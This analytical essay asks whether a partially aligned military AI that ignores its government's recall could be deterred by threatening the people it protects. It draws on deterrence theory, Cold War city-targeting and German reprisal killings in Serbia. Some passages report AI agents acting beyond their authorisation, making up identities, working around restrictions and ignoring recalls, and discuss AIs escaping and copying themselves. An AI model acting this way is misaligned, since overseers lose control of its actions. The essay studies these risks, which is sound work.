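# Deterring a military AI by threatening the people it was built to protect

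## The question and the conditions a hostage threat must meet

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm in return. Deterrence theory assumes that the threatened party, usually a government, hears the threat, has something to lose and controls the forces that would carry out the act. The last assumption would fail if a military AI stopped obeying its government. A rival state could still threaten the government, but the government could no longer call off the AI. If the AI still valued the people or the land its makers built it to defend, the rival might try to deter the AI itself by threatening to harm those people.

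Suppose an air-defence system, made up of radars, interceptor missiles and software that decides when to fire, ignores its government's recall order. It keeps shooting at aircraft near the border, including some of a neighbour's, while still trying to protect its own country's cities. Complaining to the government achieves nothing, because the government also wants the shooting to stop. So the neighbour tells the system it will attack one of those cities if the shooting continues. Nuclear states threatened each other's cities throughout the Cold War, but they were threatening governments that commanded their own missiles.

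Nobody has reported a system like this one, and the terms for it are makeshift. A *drifted system* is a military AI that no longer reliably obeys its own government. The *home state* is the state that built it, and the *rival* is the state making the threat. *Partial alignment* means that a system has kept some of the goals its makers intended and has lost or changed others. The hostage question only comes up for partially aligned systems, because a system with all its intended goals would have obeyed the recall, and one with none would leave the rival nothing to threaten except the machine itself. A *hostage*, in the broad sense, is a person or thing threatened in order to make someone who values it comply; legal definitions are narrower. Words like "values" and "cares" describe how the system ranks outcomes when it chooses between actions, whether or not it feels anything.

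### What a deterrent threat consists of

The standard terms for deterrence come from the strategist Thomas Schelling, and *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) revisits them for AI. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the other side if it acts, as the neighbour does by threatening a city. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as jamming the system's radars would.

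Compellence uses a threat to make someone do something, while deterrence uses one to make them refrain. "Fire again and we strike" is deterrence if the system has stopped firing, while "Stop firing or we strike" is compellence. A rival facing a drifted system will often need compellence, because it will most likely learn that the system ignores recall orders by seeing it ignore one.

Every threat also carries a promise, the assurance that the harm will not follow if the other side complies. If the city is going to burn either way, the system has no reason to hold its fire. Lonergan lists assurance among the things that effective deterrence needs, along with clear communication, credibility, and knowledge of what the adversary values. That last item is awkward here. She points out that even the engineers who develop generative AI models struggle to reconstruct the reasoning behind a given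 output. A foreign government trying to work out what someone else's classified military software values would be worse off than the engineers. (States may also threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, but the threat there is aimed at the governments behind the projects and not at the AI.)

### Four things "still cares" could mean

A system that appears to still care about its country could have any of at least four goals, and it would respond to threats very differently depending on which one it has.

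The system might have concern for people's lives, meaning a goal that they come to no harm, whoever would cause it. A death from the rival's missile would then count against an option just as a death from the system's own falling debris does. A threat to kill people can influence the system through this goal.

The system might instead have only a constraint, a rule against harming the protected people itself. Such a rule covers only the system's own acts, so if the rival bombs a city because the system kept firing, the system has not broken it. A pure constraint therefore gives the rival no leverage, however strict it is. A system absolutely forbidden to kill a single citizen could still let the rival kill a million. To exploit the rule, the rival would have to arrange for the system's own shot to kill the protected people, for instance by putting them next to the target, which is shielding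 rather than a threat. This matters in practice because a cautious designer would arguably write constraints first. "Do not fire where debris would land on a town" is much easier to specify than "see to it that the town is safe".

The system might instead aim to hold territory. A threat to kill the inhabitants and leave the land untouched would then not deter it, but a threat to occupy an empty border province might.

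Finally, the system might be attached to the task of defending, measured by interceptions made rather than lives saved. Threatening to launch missiles at a city can then backfire, because the system would lose nothing it values and would gain targets to intercept. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten its means of intercepting, such as its launchers, and that would not be a hostage threat.

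| What the system values | "We will kill people in your cities" | "We will seize or ruin your land" | "We will destroy your launchers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's lives (concern) | Holds | Holds if people would die | Holds as far as the launchers save lives |
| Not harming people itself (constraint) | No hold | No hold | No hold |
| Territory | Holds only if the land suffers too | Holds | Holds as far as the launchers protect land |
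| The task of intercepting | No hold; may invite firing | No hold | Holds |

A real system could combine several of these, and its behaviour on an ordinary day would not show which, though its behaviour in unusual situations might. Defending a town that everyone has left would suggest attachment to territory, because concern for lives gives no reason to defend it. Another useful test is whether the system passes up an easy interception at sea to guard a crowded district where it will probably miss. A rival that has seen neither situation can only guess which of these the system combines.

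### The basic condition

The system must care about the people threatened, and the threat must also outweigh what the system gains by defying it. Let L be the number of lives at risk and w the weight the system gives each one, with w = 1 meaning full weight. Let p1 be the chance that the harm happens if the system acts, and p0 the chance if it refrains. Let g be what the system gains from acting, measured in lives at full weight, so that g = 20,000 means the act is worth as much to it as 20,000 such lives.

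If the system acts, it gets g and expects to lose w × L × p1. If it refrains, it gets nothing and still expects to lose w × L × p0. It does better to refrain when

w × L × (p1 − p0) > g

Suppose the city holds a million people, the system estimates the chance of a strike at 0.30 if it fires and 0.05 if it does not, and g is 20,000. Firing raises the chance by 0.25, which adds 250,000 expected deaths. The threat can deter the system only if w exceeds 20,000 / 250,000, or 0.08.

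Even a system that counted each citizen at only about a twelfth of full weight would meet this condition. But the result depends heavily on p0, which is the term that assurance affects. If the system thinks the rival will probably strike anyway and puts p0 at 0.25, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and w has to exceed 0.4. At p0 = 0.29, w has to exceed 2, so even a system that gave every citizen full weight would fire.

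A rival cannot always fix this by making the threat bigger. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* explains that greater power makes threats more credible but assurances less so, which is why powerful states need a reputation for restraint. Suppose the rival moves more missiles to the border, and the system's estimates rise from 0.30 to 0.50 if it fires and from 0.05 to 0.35 if it does not. The threat is now more frightening, but the bar has risen from 0.08 to about 0.13. The article's evidence comes from a survey experiment on US citizens, so it is unclear whether software would interpret a military build-up the same way.

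There is a further catch for a system whose whole job is protection. It may be firing *because* it expects firing to save the very people under threat. If it expects to save S of them, its gain is w × S, the weight appears on both sides, and it cancels. The condition becomes L × (p1 − p0) > S. With the figures above, a system that expected its interceptions to save 300,000 citizens would not stop for a threat that added 250,000 expected deaths, no matter how much it cared about them. Caring more would only raise the stakes on both sides equally. (It might also attack the rival's missiles before they could launch, which is pre-emption, and the inequality leaves that option out.)

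Because all of these probabilities are the system's own estimates, the system must both understand the threat and believe it, requirements that are easy to overlook when both parties are human. Air-defence software takes in radar tracks and commands from its own side, and it may have no channel that carries a foreign ultimatum to the part that decides whether to fire. If the system never connects its firing with the strike on the city, then p1 equals p0 in its estimates, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the size of w makes no difference. Its makers will also have had good reason to train it to distrust messages from the enemy, since otherwise the enemy could disable it by telling it to stand down, but that training would also make it distrust honest threats.

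### A threat that failed: Newbury, 1152

People have defied threats of this kind, and one of the best-known cases shows how hard it is to say afterwards why the threat failed. In 1152, during the civil war between King Stephen and the Empress Matilda for the English crown, a baron named John Marshal held a castle at Newbury for Matilda. Stephen's first assault hurt the garrison badly, and John asked for a truce to get Matilda's permission to surrender. Stephen agreed on condition that John hand over hostages, including his son William, who was about five. John used the truce to fill the castle with men and supplies. When Stephen came back and threatened to hang the boy, John is supposed to have answered that he did not care, since he still had the hammers and anvils to make better sons.

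Stephen did not hang William. According to the medieval verse biography *History of William Marshal*, quoted in Get History's *William Marshal*, the boy's innocent questions charmed the king, who declared that only someone with "a very cruel heart" could let him die. The castle eventually fell, and William grew up to be regent of England.

The obvious reading, which Friedman adopts in *The Hostage Problem*, is that w was close to zero and Stephen overestimated what the boy was worth to his father. Chadwick, a historical novelist, gives reasons for doubt in her essay *Anvils and Hammers*. The line about the anvils appears only in the verse biography, which the Marshal family commissioned to celebrate itself, and hammers and anvils were a pun on the family name, because "marshal" was also a word for a blacksmith. She thinks John may well have valued his son but was weighing him against the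 castle at Wallingford, Stephen's next objective. In her view, losing Wallingford would probably have brought down Matilda's whole cause, and every day that Newbury held out was a day gained for it. On that account, w was high and g was enormous.

John may also have judged, correctly, that Stephen would not do it, in which case p1 was low. He would have given the same answer out of indifference, desperation or a good guess about the king's character. Likewise, a rival that threatened a drifted system and met defiance could not conclude that the system did not care. The system might not have believed the threat, and responding with a larger one might then make matters worse.

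Friedman adds that once John had broken his word, killing William gained Stephen nothing. Game theorists would say the threat was not subgame perfect, meaning that when the time came, carrying it out was no longer the threatener's best move. Friedman suggests that Stephen might have done better to be the sort of man who would kill the boy anyway, since John might then have been less willing to cheat him. A rival state has the same problem. Destroying a city after the system has fired does not bring the aircraft back, and a system that can reason about this will lower its estimate of p1.

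Friedman compares this with the Norse myth of the wolf Fenrir, who let the gods tie him up only after the god Tyr put a hand in his mouth as a guarantee. The gods kept him bound, and Fenrir bit off Tyr's hand. The threat was credible, and Tyr presumably valued his hand, but the gods cared more about keeping the wolf bound.

### What makes a good hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson analyzed what hostages do by studying how firms get each other to keep promises when going to court is slow or useless. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he argued that businesses routinely use the economic equivalent of hostages, and he developed the model in his 1985 book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*.

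A supplier has to spend k on equipment that is useless for any other customer, and can then make the product at a unit cost v. The buyer places an order but may cancel after learning what the product will sell for, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The supplier charges more because a cancellation would leave it stuck with the equipment. The buyer can get a lower price by posting a hostage, something it forfeits to the supplier if it cancels. The hostage is worth h to the buyer and some fraction of h to the supplier.

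With k = 0.10 and v = 0.30 in Williamson's equations and no hostage, the supplier breaks even at a price of 0.50, and the buyer goes through with the purchase only if the product will fetch more than that. If the buyer posts a hostage worth 0.10 to itself and nothing to the supplier, the price drops to about 0.46, and the buyer goes through with the purchase whenever the product will fetch more than about 0.36. The whole effect comes from what the buyer would lose, since the supplier would gain nothing from keeping the hostage.

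If the supplier values the hostage as much as the buyer does, the price falls further, to 0.40, because the supplier now gets compensation when orders fall through. So when the holder needs compensation, Williamson wants the hostage to be worth as much to the holder as to the giver. But a holder who values the hostage may contrive a breach to keep it. When the hostage serves only to show that the giver is reliable, Williamson recommends removing that temptation. For example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the ugly one. In Friedman's version, a merchant leaves his eldest son with a trading partner instead of a cash deposit, because the partner could gain by stealing cash but usually not by keeping someone else's son.

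A rival trying to restrain a drifted system wants restraint, not compensation, so it should prefer a hostage that the system values and the rival has no use for. Cities fit that description badly because a rival at war may want to destroy a city's factories or take its port, which gives it a motive to strike whether or not the system complies. A system that can see this motive will raise p0. It may also expect the rival to invent a violation, as Williamson's suppliers might contrive a breach.

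In Williamson's model, the buyer offers the hostage and gets something for it, whereas neither the drifted system nor anyone in the threatened city has offered anything or made a bargain. Williamson separates commitments like the buyer's, which support an exchange, from threats, which belong to conflict. His model explains where the rival's leverage would come from, but it gives no reason to expect the mutual benefit that makes hostages attractive in business.

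### Whether threats can work on an uncontrolled AI at all

Some specialists doubt that any of this applies to a machine. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that deterrence relies on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They say a highly capable, self-preserving AI outside human control probably would not share those incentives. Once it could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy, they argue, sanctions and legal liability would stop working, and physical force might too. They conclude that retaliation could not coerce such an AI, and recommend monitoring, tighter secrecy about how defenders detect malicious AI, and teams prepared in advance for an escape.

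The Los Alamos conclusion goes further than its argument supports. A highly capable AI would presumably be good at perceiving threats and weighing costs, so the argument depends on the claim that there would be nothing to punish. That claim follows from the kind of AI it describes. A system that values only its own survival and has copies in a dozen countries has little to lose. But one that cares about a population could be threatened through those people, who live in known locations and cannot be backed up. Even if the argument holds for the AI it describes, it does not settle the partially aligned case.

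*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, treats AIs as parties that can bargain or fight, using political scientists' model of wars between states. Two sides want shares of the same resources. War gives everything to the winner but destroys part of it. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war. Threats and deals therefore make sense with an AI for the same reason as with a state. Wars happen when the two sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

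He thinks both failures are especially likely with AIs. Their capabilities are hard to measure and their inner workings hard to interpret, so the two sides will estimate the odds differently. And if AIs keep getting stronger, humans have a reason to fight before AIs gain the advantage. This second problem further weakens the assurance in the air-defence case, because a rival that expects the system to improve has a motive to strike now, even if it promised not to.

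States at war sometimes spare each other's civilians because each side's civilians are exposed to the other. With AIs, Goldstein writes, "There may be no AI civilians, and no AI hostages." But if an AI were partially aligned, the people it cares about would serve as hostages. To reduce the risk of war, Goldstein suggests giving each AI system a strong national identity as part of a human state, so that AIs identify with existing countries and not with a new government of their own. If that worked, and the identity included concern for the country's people, it would also create such hostages.

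The two sides disagree partly because they picture different AIs. Generous and colleagues have in mind one that has already escaped and can supply itself. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power because he thinks strategic models stop being interesting for vastly stronger ones. An air-defence system with fixed launchers and a limited stock of missiles is closer to Goldstein's case. Threats against such a system could work in principle, depending on what it values and believes.

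### What the 2026 incidents show about drift

Some recent but limited evidence supports the premise that a system might stop obeying. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion article in Eurasia Review, recounts two disclosures. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that AI agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs during a cyber evaluation. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and made up identities to win approval, which a human maintainer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, the developers had switched off their cyber safeguards for the test, and staff isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data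 they were not supposed to have. The company said the harm was minimal.

The article treats these as cases of excessive persistence rather than hostility, with systems exceeding their authority to finish an assigned job. It also describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which a recall fails without any rebellion: an operator withdraws permission, the screen confirms it, and a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments anyway.

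If military systems drifted in that way, the goal most likely to survive would be the task itself. A rival could not deter an AI that cared only about its task by threatening a city, and an attack on the city may even give the AI an opportunity. But this is an extrapolation from office software and test environments. The incidents provide no evidence about national loyalty, since nobody had given those agents a country to defend.

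## Cold War cities as hostages

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill tens of millions of the other's people in a day, and neither could do much to stop such an attack. Strategists came to describe the two populations as hostages. This is the nearest large-scale precedent for threatening the cities that a drifted system was built to protect. Declassified American papers show officials arguing about whether Soviet leaders cared enough about their people for the threat to work.

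### Hostages who stayed at home

Rulers who distrusted each other used to back their promises by handing over hostages. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that a stable balance of terror was the same exchange on an enormous scale. Each side could kill the other's women and children while they stayed in their own homes thousands of miles away. No court could enforce a promise between the superpowers, and Schelling thought hostages might be the only way such enemies could strike a bargain.

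In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling retold a story from Herodotus about hostages. The Athenian tyrant Hippias was under siege in the Acropolis but had plenty of food, so the besiegers would probably have given up and gone home. Then they caught the children of the besieged on their way out of the country, and Hippias agreed to leave Attica within five days. Schelling noted that buzz bombs and nuclear weapons can kill children at long distance, so an attacker can hold them hostage without capturing them first.

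The same chapter separates the power to hurt from brute force, which destroys, disarms or seizes. Brute force works regardless of what its target wants, so it can be used on "weeds or floods" as well as on armies. Hurting people achieves almost nothing directly, and matters only because someone may change course to avoid more of it. In Schelling's example, killing a hundred million Soviet citizens would not have stopped a Soviet attack already under way. The prospect of those deaths could only give Moscow a reason not to attack. Schelling wrote that hostages "represent the power to hurt in its purest form."

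In the air-defence case, bombing the launchers would be brute force, and threatening a city would rely on the power to hurt.

Armies have always been able to slaughter civilians, but they usually had to defeat the opposing troops first. In Schelling's view, nuclear missiles changed this, which bombers had not quite done in Europe during the Second World War. With nuclear missiles, a country could devastate another without winning a battle, so two enemies could hold each other's people hostage at the same time.

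### How McNamara chose the number

Robert McNamara, US defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, at first tried to move the threat away from cities. In a 1962 speech, he said that the main aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy the enemy's forces, not his civilian population. Schelling noticed that this still held the cities hostage, because the United States would spare them in order to keep threatening them. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling traced the idea to King Archidamus of Sparta. Some 2,400 years earlier, Archidamus had advised treating the enemy's land as a hostage, since people give way more readily while they still have something to lose.

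By the end of 1963 McNamara had changed his mind about the no-cities policy. His reasons are not altogether clear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), a history that favours targeting forces. The armed services could use the policy to justify bigger budgets, and he had come to think that the horror of an all-out exchange was the best protection against one. His new standard, which he called *assured destruction*, required the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society even after absorbing a surprise attack.

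This required an estimate of how much destruction would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. In a draft memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara admitted that this question "cannot be answered precisely." He thought it reasonable to assume that killing a quarter of the Soviet population, about 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough, because any industrialized nation would find such punishment intolerable. The figures usually cited are somewhat lower, at 20 to 25 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked for McNamara, later described these figures as McNamara's own judgment, which the president and Congress accepted.

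Calculations by Enthoven's office, summarized in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, suggest why the standard was set where it was. A hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. A second hundred would raise those figures only to 21 and 72 percent, and further warheads would add much less. The standard sits roughly where further destruction began to require many more warheads. It also helped McNamara hold down spending, because any offensive forces beyond it had to be justified by their ability to limit damage to the United States.

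None of this was evidence of how much Soviet leaders would give up to save their people. In the basic condition, L is the number of lives at risk and w is the weight the threatened party gives to each life. McNamara's staff calculated L carefully, but he made an untested assumption about w. In *How Much is Enough?*, Payne criticizes the resulting habit of judging deterrence by counting the surviving weapons needed to threaten a chosen set of targets.

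The war plan adopted in 1962 assigned only 18 percent of American nuclear weapons to cities and industry. McNamara left it in place even though it did not match his speeches. Donald Brennan, a critic at the Hudson Institute, put "mutual" in front of "assured destruction" to get the acronym MAD.

### Why the 1972 treaty limited defences

If peace depends on each side being able to hurt the other, defending cities becomes dangerous. A government whose people were safe could attack without fear of retaliation, and a rival about to lose its hostages would have a reason to strike before those defenses were finished.

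Schelling therefore put protecting the weapons ahead of protecting the cities. He wrote that an air defence with an even chance of saving Chicago was discouraging, but that one that saved a large fraction of the bombers might guarantee retaliation severe enough to deter the Russians. He even saw some merit in larger arsenals. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after a surprise attack in order to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. If both sides had large arsenals, neither could easily build enough missiles to disarm the other.

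In 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites. Two sites could not shield a whole population, so each government left most of its people exposed to the other's missiles. Neither could expect to attack without being hit in return.

Cost explains the treaty almost as well. McNamara's memorandum put the price of a missile defence at $8 billion to $24 billion over five years, depending partly on whether it covered 11 cities or 47. The Soviets could offset it by building more missiles, for substantially less than the United States would spend to keep up. Enthoven's office found that the number of deaths would be very high whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52. Giving up a defence that does not work is a small concession, so the treaty is weaker evidence for the hostage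 idea than it first appears. But McNamara was at least thinking in those terms, since he suggested the Soviets might build the extra missiles because they saw American defences as a threat to "their assured destruction capability."

### The argument over what Soviet leaders valued

In 1959, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* warned that the threat could fail because Soviet leaders might accept 10 million dead if they thought waiting would risk far more damage. Even leaders who cared a great deal about those 10 million could reason this way.

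In the 1970s, James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon and Ford, raised the separate problem that Moscow might not believe the threat. He said that if the Soviets attacked something other than American cities, a threat to destroy all of their cities would in most circumstances have a credibility "close to zero," because they could destroy American cities in return. In January 1974 Nixon ordered planners to prepare smaller and more selective strikes. The guidance Schlesinger signed that April still called for damaging about 70 percent of the economic base supporting the war, but it also targeted political and military leaders.

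Other officials doubted that Soviet leaders valued their population enough to be deterred by threats against it. In November 1978, the former State Department official Leon Sloss finished a targeting review for the Carter administration. The review concluded that the Soviets had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war." On that view, deterring them meant threatening what they would need to win, including their armed forces, command posts and supporting installations.

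Carter's advisers argued about what deterred Moscow on 4 April 1979, according to minutes published with the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, agreed that the threat to the Soviet population was the real deterrent. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, disagreed. They had intelligence services, decades of diplomatic contact and a human opponent, but still could not agree on what that opponent valued.

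Marshall Shulman, the State Department's top adviser on Soviet affairs, suspected that his colleagues were reading too much into Soviet military literature. He pointed out that Soviets reading American military writing could easily conclude that the United States held the same beliefs. Later research mostly supports him. The National Security Archive reports that post-Cold War studies suggest Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win, had no working definition of victory and had little confidence that their country would survive.

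### Presidential Directive 59

By the time Shulman wrote that, the decision had gone the other way. On 25 July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, the fullest statement of what officials called the countervailing strategy. Carter (1980) wrote in *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* that an adversary considering aggression should recognize that no plausible outcome would be a victory "on any plausible definition of victory." The first American response would mainly target military forces and the means of controlling them. Planners would also prepare attacks on the Soviet system of political control and on industry in general, which a president could order promptly or withhold for a long time.

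The population was still a hostage under this plan, but the United States now also threatened what Soviet leaders needed to rule and to fight. In the air-defence example, the equivalent would be to threaten the launchers as well as the city.

Brzezinski, one of the directive's two main sponsors, wanted flexibility. He thought all-out nuclear war became more likely if it was the only kind the United States could fight. A year earlier he had argued that Soviet leaders did care about their people, so the directive did not come simply from a belief that they didn't. His aides Odom and Welch (1980) also told him in *Nuclear Employment PD* that there were "excellent reasons, operational and political" for the president to sign the directive.

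The directive leaked within weeks. Herbert Scoville, a former government official, objected that searching for "less fearsome options" would weaken the inhibitions against using nuclear weapons at all. Shulman worried that the emphasis on targeting leaders and their communications would make the Soviets feel more vulnerable and the balance less stable. A leader who expects the first missiles to land on his headquarters has a reason to fire early. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left "to turn off the war" if American missiles had destroyed the Soviet command centres. The critics did not know that the directive also included a planned option to launch on warning of an attack, which White House staff had opposed as "operationally a very dangerous thing."

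Brown replied that the new strategy was less of a departure than people claimed. He said assured destruction remained the "bedrock" of deterrence, but the United States also needed plans that posed a more credible threat than an all-out attack on Soviet cities and industry. The war plan had always given priority to military targets, which supports his point about continuity. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant and one of the directive's main drafters, thought rapid escalation unlikely. He argued that national leaders would realize how few weapons they had and would not "waste" them on non-military targets, so days and weeks would pass while each side looked for targets worth hitting.

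Stone's objection is the hardest to answer. A threat can end a war only if someone on the other side can accept the terms and make the forces obey. Odom expected a slow, deliberate war, which required a working government and communications in Moscow, but the directive listed the means of control among the first targets.

### What the absence of nuclear war can prove

No nuclear war followed, perhaps because the hostage threat worked or because Soviet leaders never wanted to attack. Another possible explanation is the nuclear taboo, a shared sense that using these weapons is unacceptable, which the Alexander Hamilton Society (2025) lists as a topic in its reading guide to *Arms and Influence*. Luck may also have played a part.

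Even if fear of retaliation deterred Soviet leaders, it is unclear what they were afraid of losing. A strike that killed a quarter of the population would also have killed many of the leaders, wrecked the army and ended the Communist Party's hold on power, so even leaders who cared only about themselves would have had good reason to avoid it. American officials threatened cities in their speeches, while American war plans mostly targeted military forces, so nobody can separate the effects of the two threats.

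Schelling wrote that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out, so an absence of destruction does not show whether a threat was idle or effective. Wars in which governments did bomb each other's cities provide better evidence, and it is discouraging for anyone planning to use hostages. In Schelling's account, the early raids on London in 1940 threatened Londoners with pain, but Churchill saw them mainly as a cause of inefficiency that made people late for work. The fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce him. Neither strategic bombing nor the German V-weapons decided the war in Europe by terror. Schelling's great exception was the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan.

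Churchill presumably cared about Londoners, but he had to weigh their lives against national survival, and a government in that position will accept a great many deaths. Nuclear weapons multiplied the number of lives at risk, so it is reasonable to think the threat had some effect. We cannot tell from the Cold War how large that effect was, or how many lives had to be at risk before the threat began to matter.

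### A government that could comply

To explain coercion, Schelling described two cars meeting at an intersection. One driver can make the other give way by threatening a collision, but only if the other values his car or his limbs, sees the danger and can control his car. Schelling wrote that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

Threatening Soviet cities could deter the Soviet government because it ruled the people under threat, knew of the threat and commanded the missiles. Even if it had no compassion for its people, it had reason to want them alive, because a state needs workers, soldiers and taxpayers. It could also bargain. In 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the United States, which left Soviet cities open to attack by limiting missile defences.

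With a drifted system, no single party both governs the city and can stop the firing. The home government badly wants to save the city but cannot stop the system. The system has no use for the city's taxes or soldiers, so it would have a reason to spare the people there only if concern for them had survived from its training. A rival also could not count on the restraint that the two superpowers agreed to in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, because an air-defence system would be trying to shield the hostages the whole time.

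## German reprisals in Serbia, 1941

In the autumn of 1941, the German army in occupied Serbia tried to stop guerrilla attacks by shooting a hundred civilians for every soldier it lost. No government could call the guerrillas off. They belonged to two competing movements that both cared about Serb civilians to some degree, but the movements reacted in opposite ways. This is the closest historical match for a rival that threatens the people a drifted system was built to protect. Germany corresponds to the rival, and the exiled Yugoslav government corresponds to the home state.

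### Two movements and an absent government

Germany invaded Yugoslavia on 6 April 1941 and defeated it in less than two weeks. The king and his ministers went into exile, eventually in London. The Germans kept a reduced Serbia of about 3.8 million people under military occupation, with a puppet government in Belgrade that could not control the countryside.

Colonel Draža Mihailović, an officer of the defeated army, led the Chetniks, Serbian nationalists who wanted to restore the monarchy. They had around 20,000 fighters in Serbia that autumn. The communist Partisans, led by Josip Broz Tito, had about 8,000 and wanted a revolution. Tito's movement was open to all of Yugoslavia's peoples, but in Serbia in 1941 nearly all its members were Serbs too. The Partisans began their attacks in early July, shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and by late August the two movements were fighting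 the Germans together.

Threatening the ministers in London would have achieved nothing, because they had no practical way to stop either movement. Mihailović was loyal to them, and they made him army minister in January 1942, but they could not control him from England. The Partisans intended to replace them. So the Germans tried to deter the fighters themselves by threatening the people they lived among.

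The comparison with a military AI is weakest on that last detail. Guerrillas get food, shelter and recruits from nearby villages, so they have selfish reasons to worry about the villagers. A drifted system would lack those reasons.

### The price of a soldier

On 16 September 1941, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel signed an order from Hitler for German troops to shoot 100 hostages for each German soldier killed and 50 for each one wounded. The troops were also to treat every attack as communist, whoever had carried it out. A similar policy had existed in Serbia since April, and the first mass executions of hostages there took place in July. In these reprisal killings, the Germans tried to deter further attacks by killing people who had not carried any out.

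The threat was unusually clear, and nobody could doubt that the Germans would carry it out. But it came with almost no assurance. General Franz Böhme, who took command in Serbia three days after Keitel signed the order, could not convincingly promise to spare the hostages because he wanted to kill them anyway. He hated Serbs and wanted revenge for the Austro-Hungarian defeats of the First World War. He told his men, "You are the avengers of those dead."

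On 29 September, Partisans and Chetniks attacked the German garrison in the town of Gornji Milanovac. The local Chetnik commander, Zvonimir Vučković, joined the attack because his side would have lost prestige if the Partisans had attacked alone. The fighting killed ten Germans and wounded 26. A Chetnik envoy then offered the garrison safe passage out and asked the Germans not to take reprisals against the town. The German commander agreed. The guerrillas surrounded and captured his company about three kilometres down the road.

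The envoy's request suggests that the Chetniks were already thinking about what the Germans might do to the townspeople. They fought anyway and then broke the agreement that might have protected the town. Hitler's formula called for 100 hostages for each German killed and 50 for each one wounded, so ten dead and 26 wounded came to 2,300 hostages.

### Kraljevo and Kragujevac

Before the Germans had collected those hostages, the two movements attacked the city of Kraljevo on 15 and 16 October, killing ten more German soldiers and wounding 14. Under the formula, 1,700 people were to be shot in reprisal. German troops shot 300 civilians on 15 October, and by the 20th they had shot 1,736 men and 19 women. Current estimates put the total at about 2,000. The victims included the entire Serbian workforce of an aircraft factory that had been producing for Germany.

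German troops carried out reprisals for the September attack in and around Kragujevac, an industrial city 37 kilometres from Gornji Milanovac. On 19 October, they shot 422 men in four nearby villages without losing a soldier. The next day they shot about 70 Jews and communists whom they had already arrested, and rounded up males between 16 and 60 in the city. When they ran short of men, they took high school students. On 21 October they marched their prisoners to fields outside the city and shot them in groups over seven hours.

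German records give 2,300 dead, while some post-war estimates ran as high as 7,000. German and Serbian scholars now put the toll at between 2,778 and 2,794, including 144 high school students. (Adding the villagers and the 70 earlier prisoners to the German figure gives 2,792, so the Germans may simply have left them out.)

According to a German report, nobody had attacked German soldiers in Kragujevac. The troops went there because "not enough hostages could be found elsewhere." They even shot some of their own informants.

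Men could improve their chances by actively helping the occupiers, but merely staying out of the fighting gave them no protection. The Germans exempted members of a Serbian fascist movement, men in vital trades and holders of special passes. The movement's officials also got more than 3,000 of the roughly 7,000 prisoners released as "genuine nationalists." These exemptions and releases were unlikely to reduce the number of deaths, since the Germans still had a quota to fill. By December, German reprisals had killed between 20,000 and 30,000 civilians in Serbia.

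### How the two movements responded

Mihailović decided to hold back and wait for an Allied landing. He concluded that while the Germans were so much stronger, killing their soldiers would only get tens of thousands of Serbs killed. Captain Bill Hudson, a British liaison officer who reached Mihailović's headquarters a few days after the massacres, remembered hearing women wailing in the fields every morning and evening. He said it "had a very strong effect on Mihailović."

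The Partisans kept fighting, and they gained recruits because the shootings drove thousands of Serbs to the guerrillas. Milovan Djilas, a Partisan commander, later wrote that the Kragujevac massacre filled Serbia with "deathly horror" and that the Chetniks took it as proof that the Partisans were provoking the Germans too early.

On 1 November, eleven days after the shootings at Kragujevac, Chetniks attacked the Partisans' territory around the town of Užice and lost. Mihailović had cut back his attacks on the Germans and made them an offer, but they attacked his forces anyway in early December, capturing 484 Chetniks and losing one soldier.

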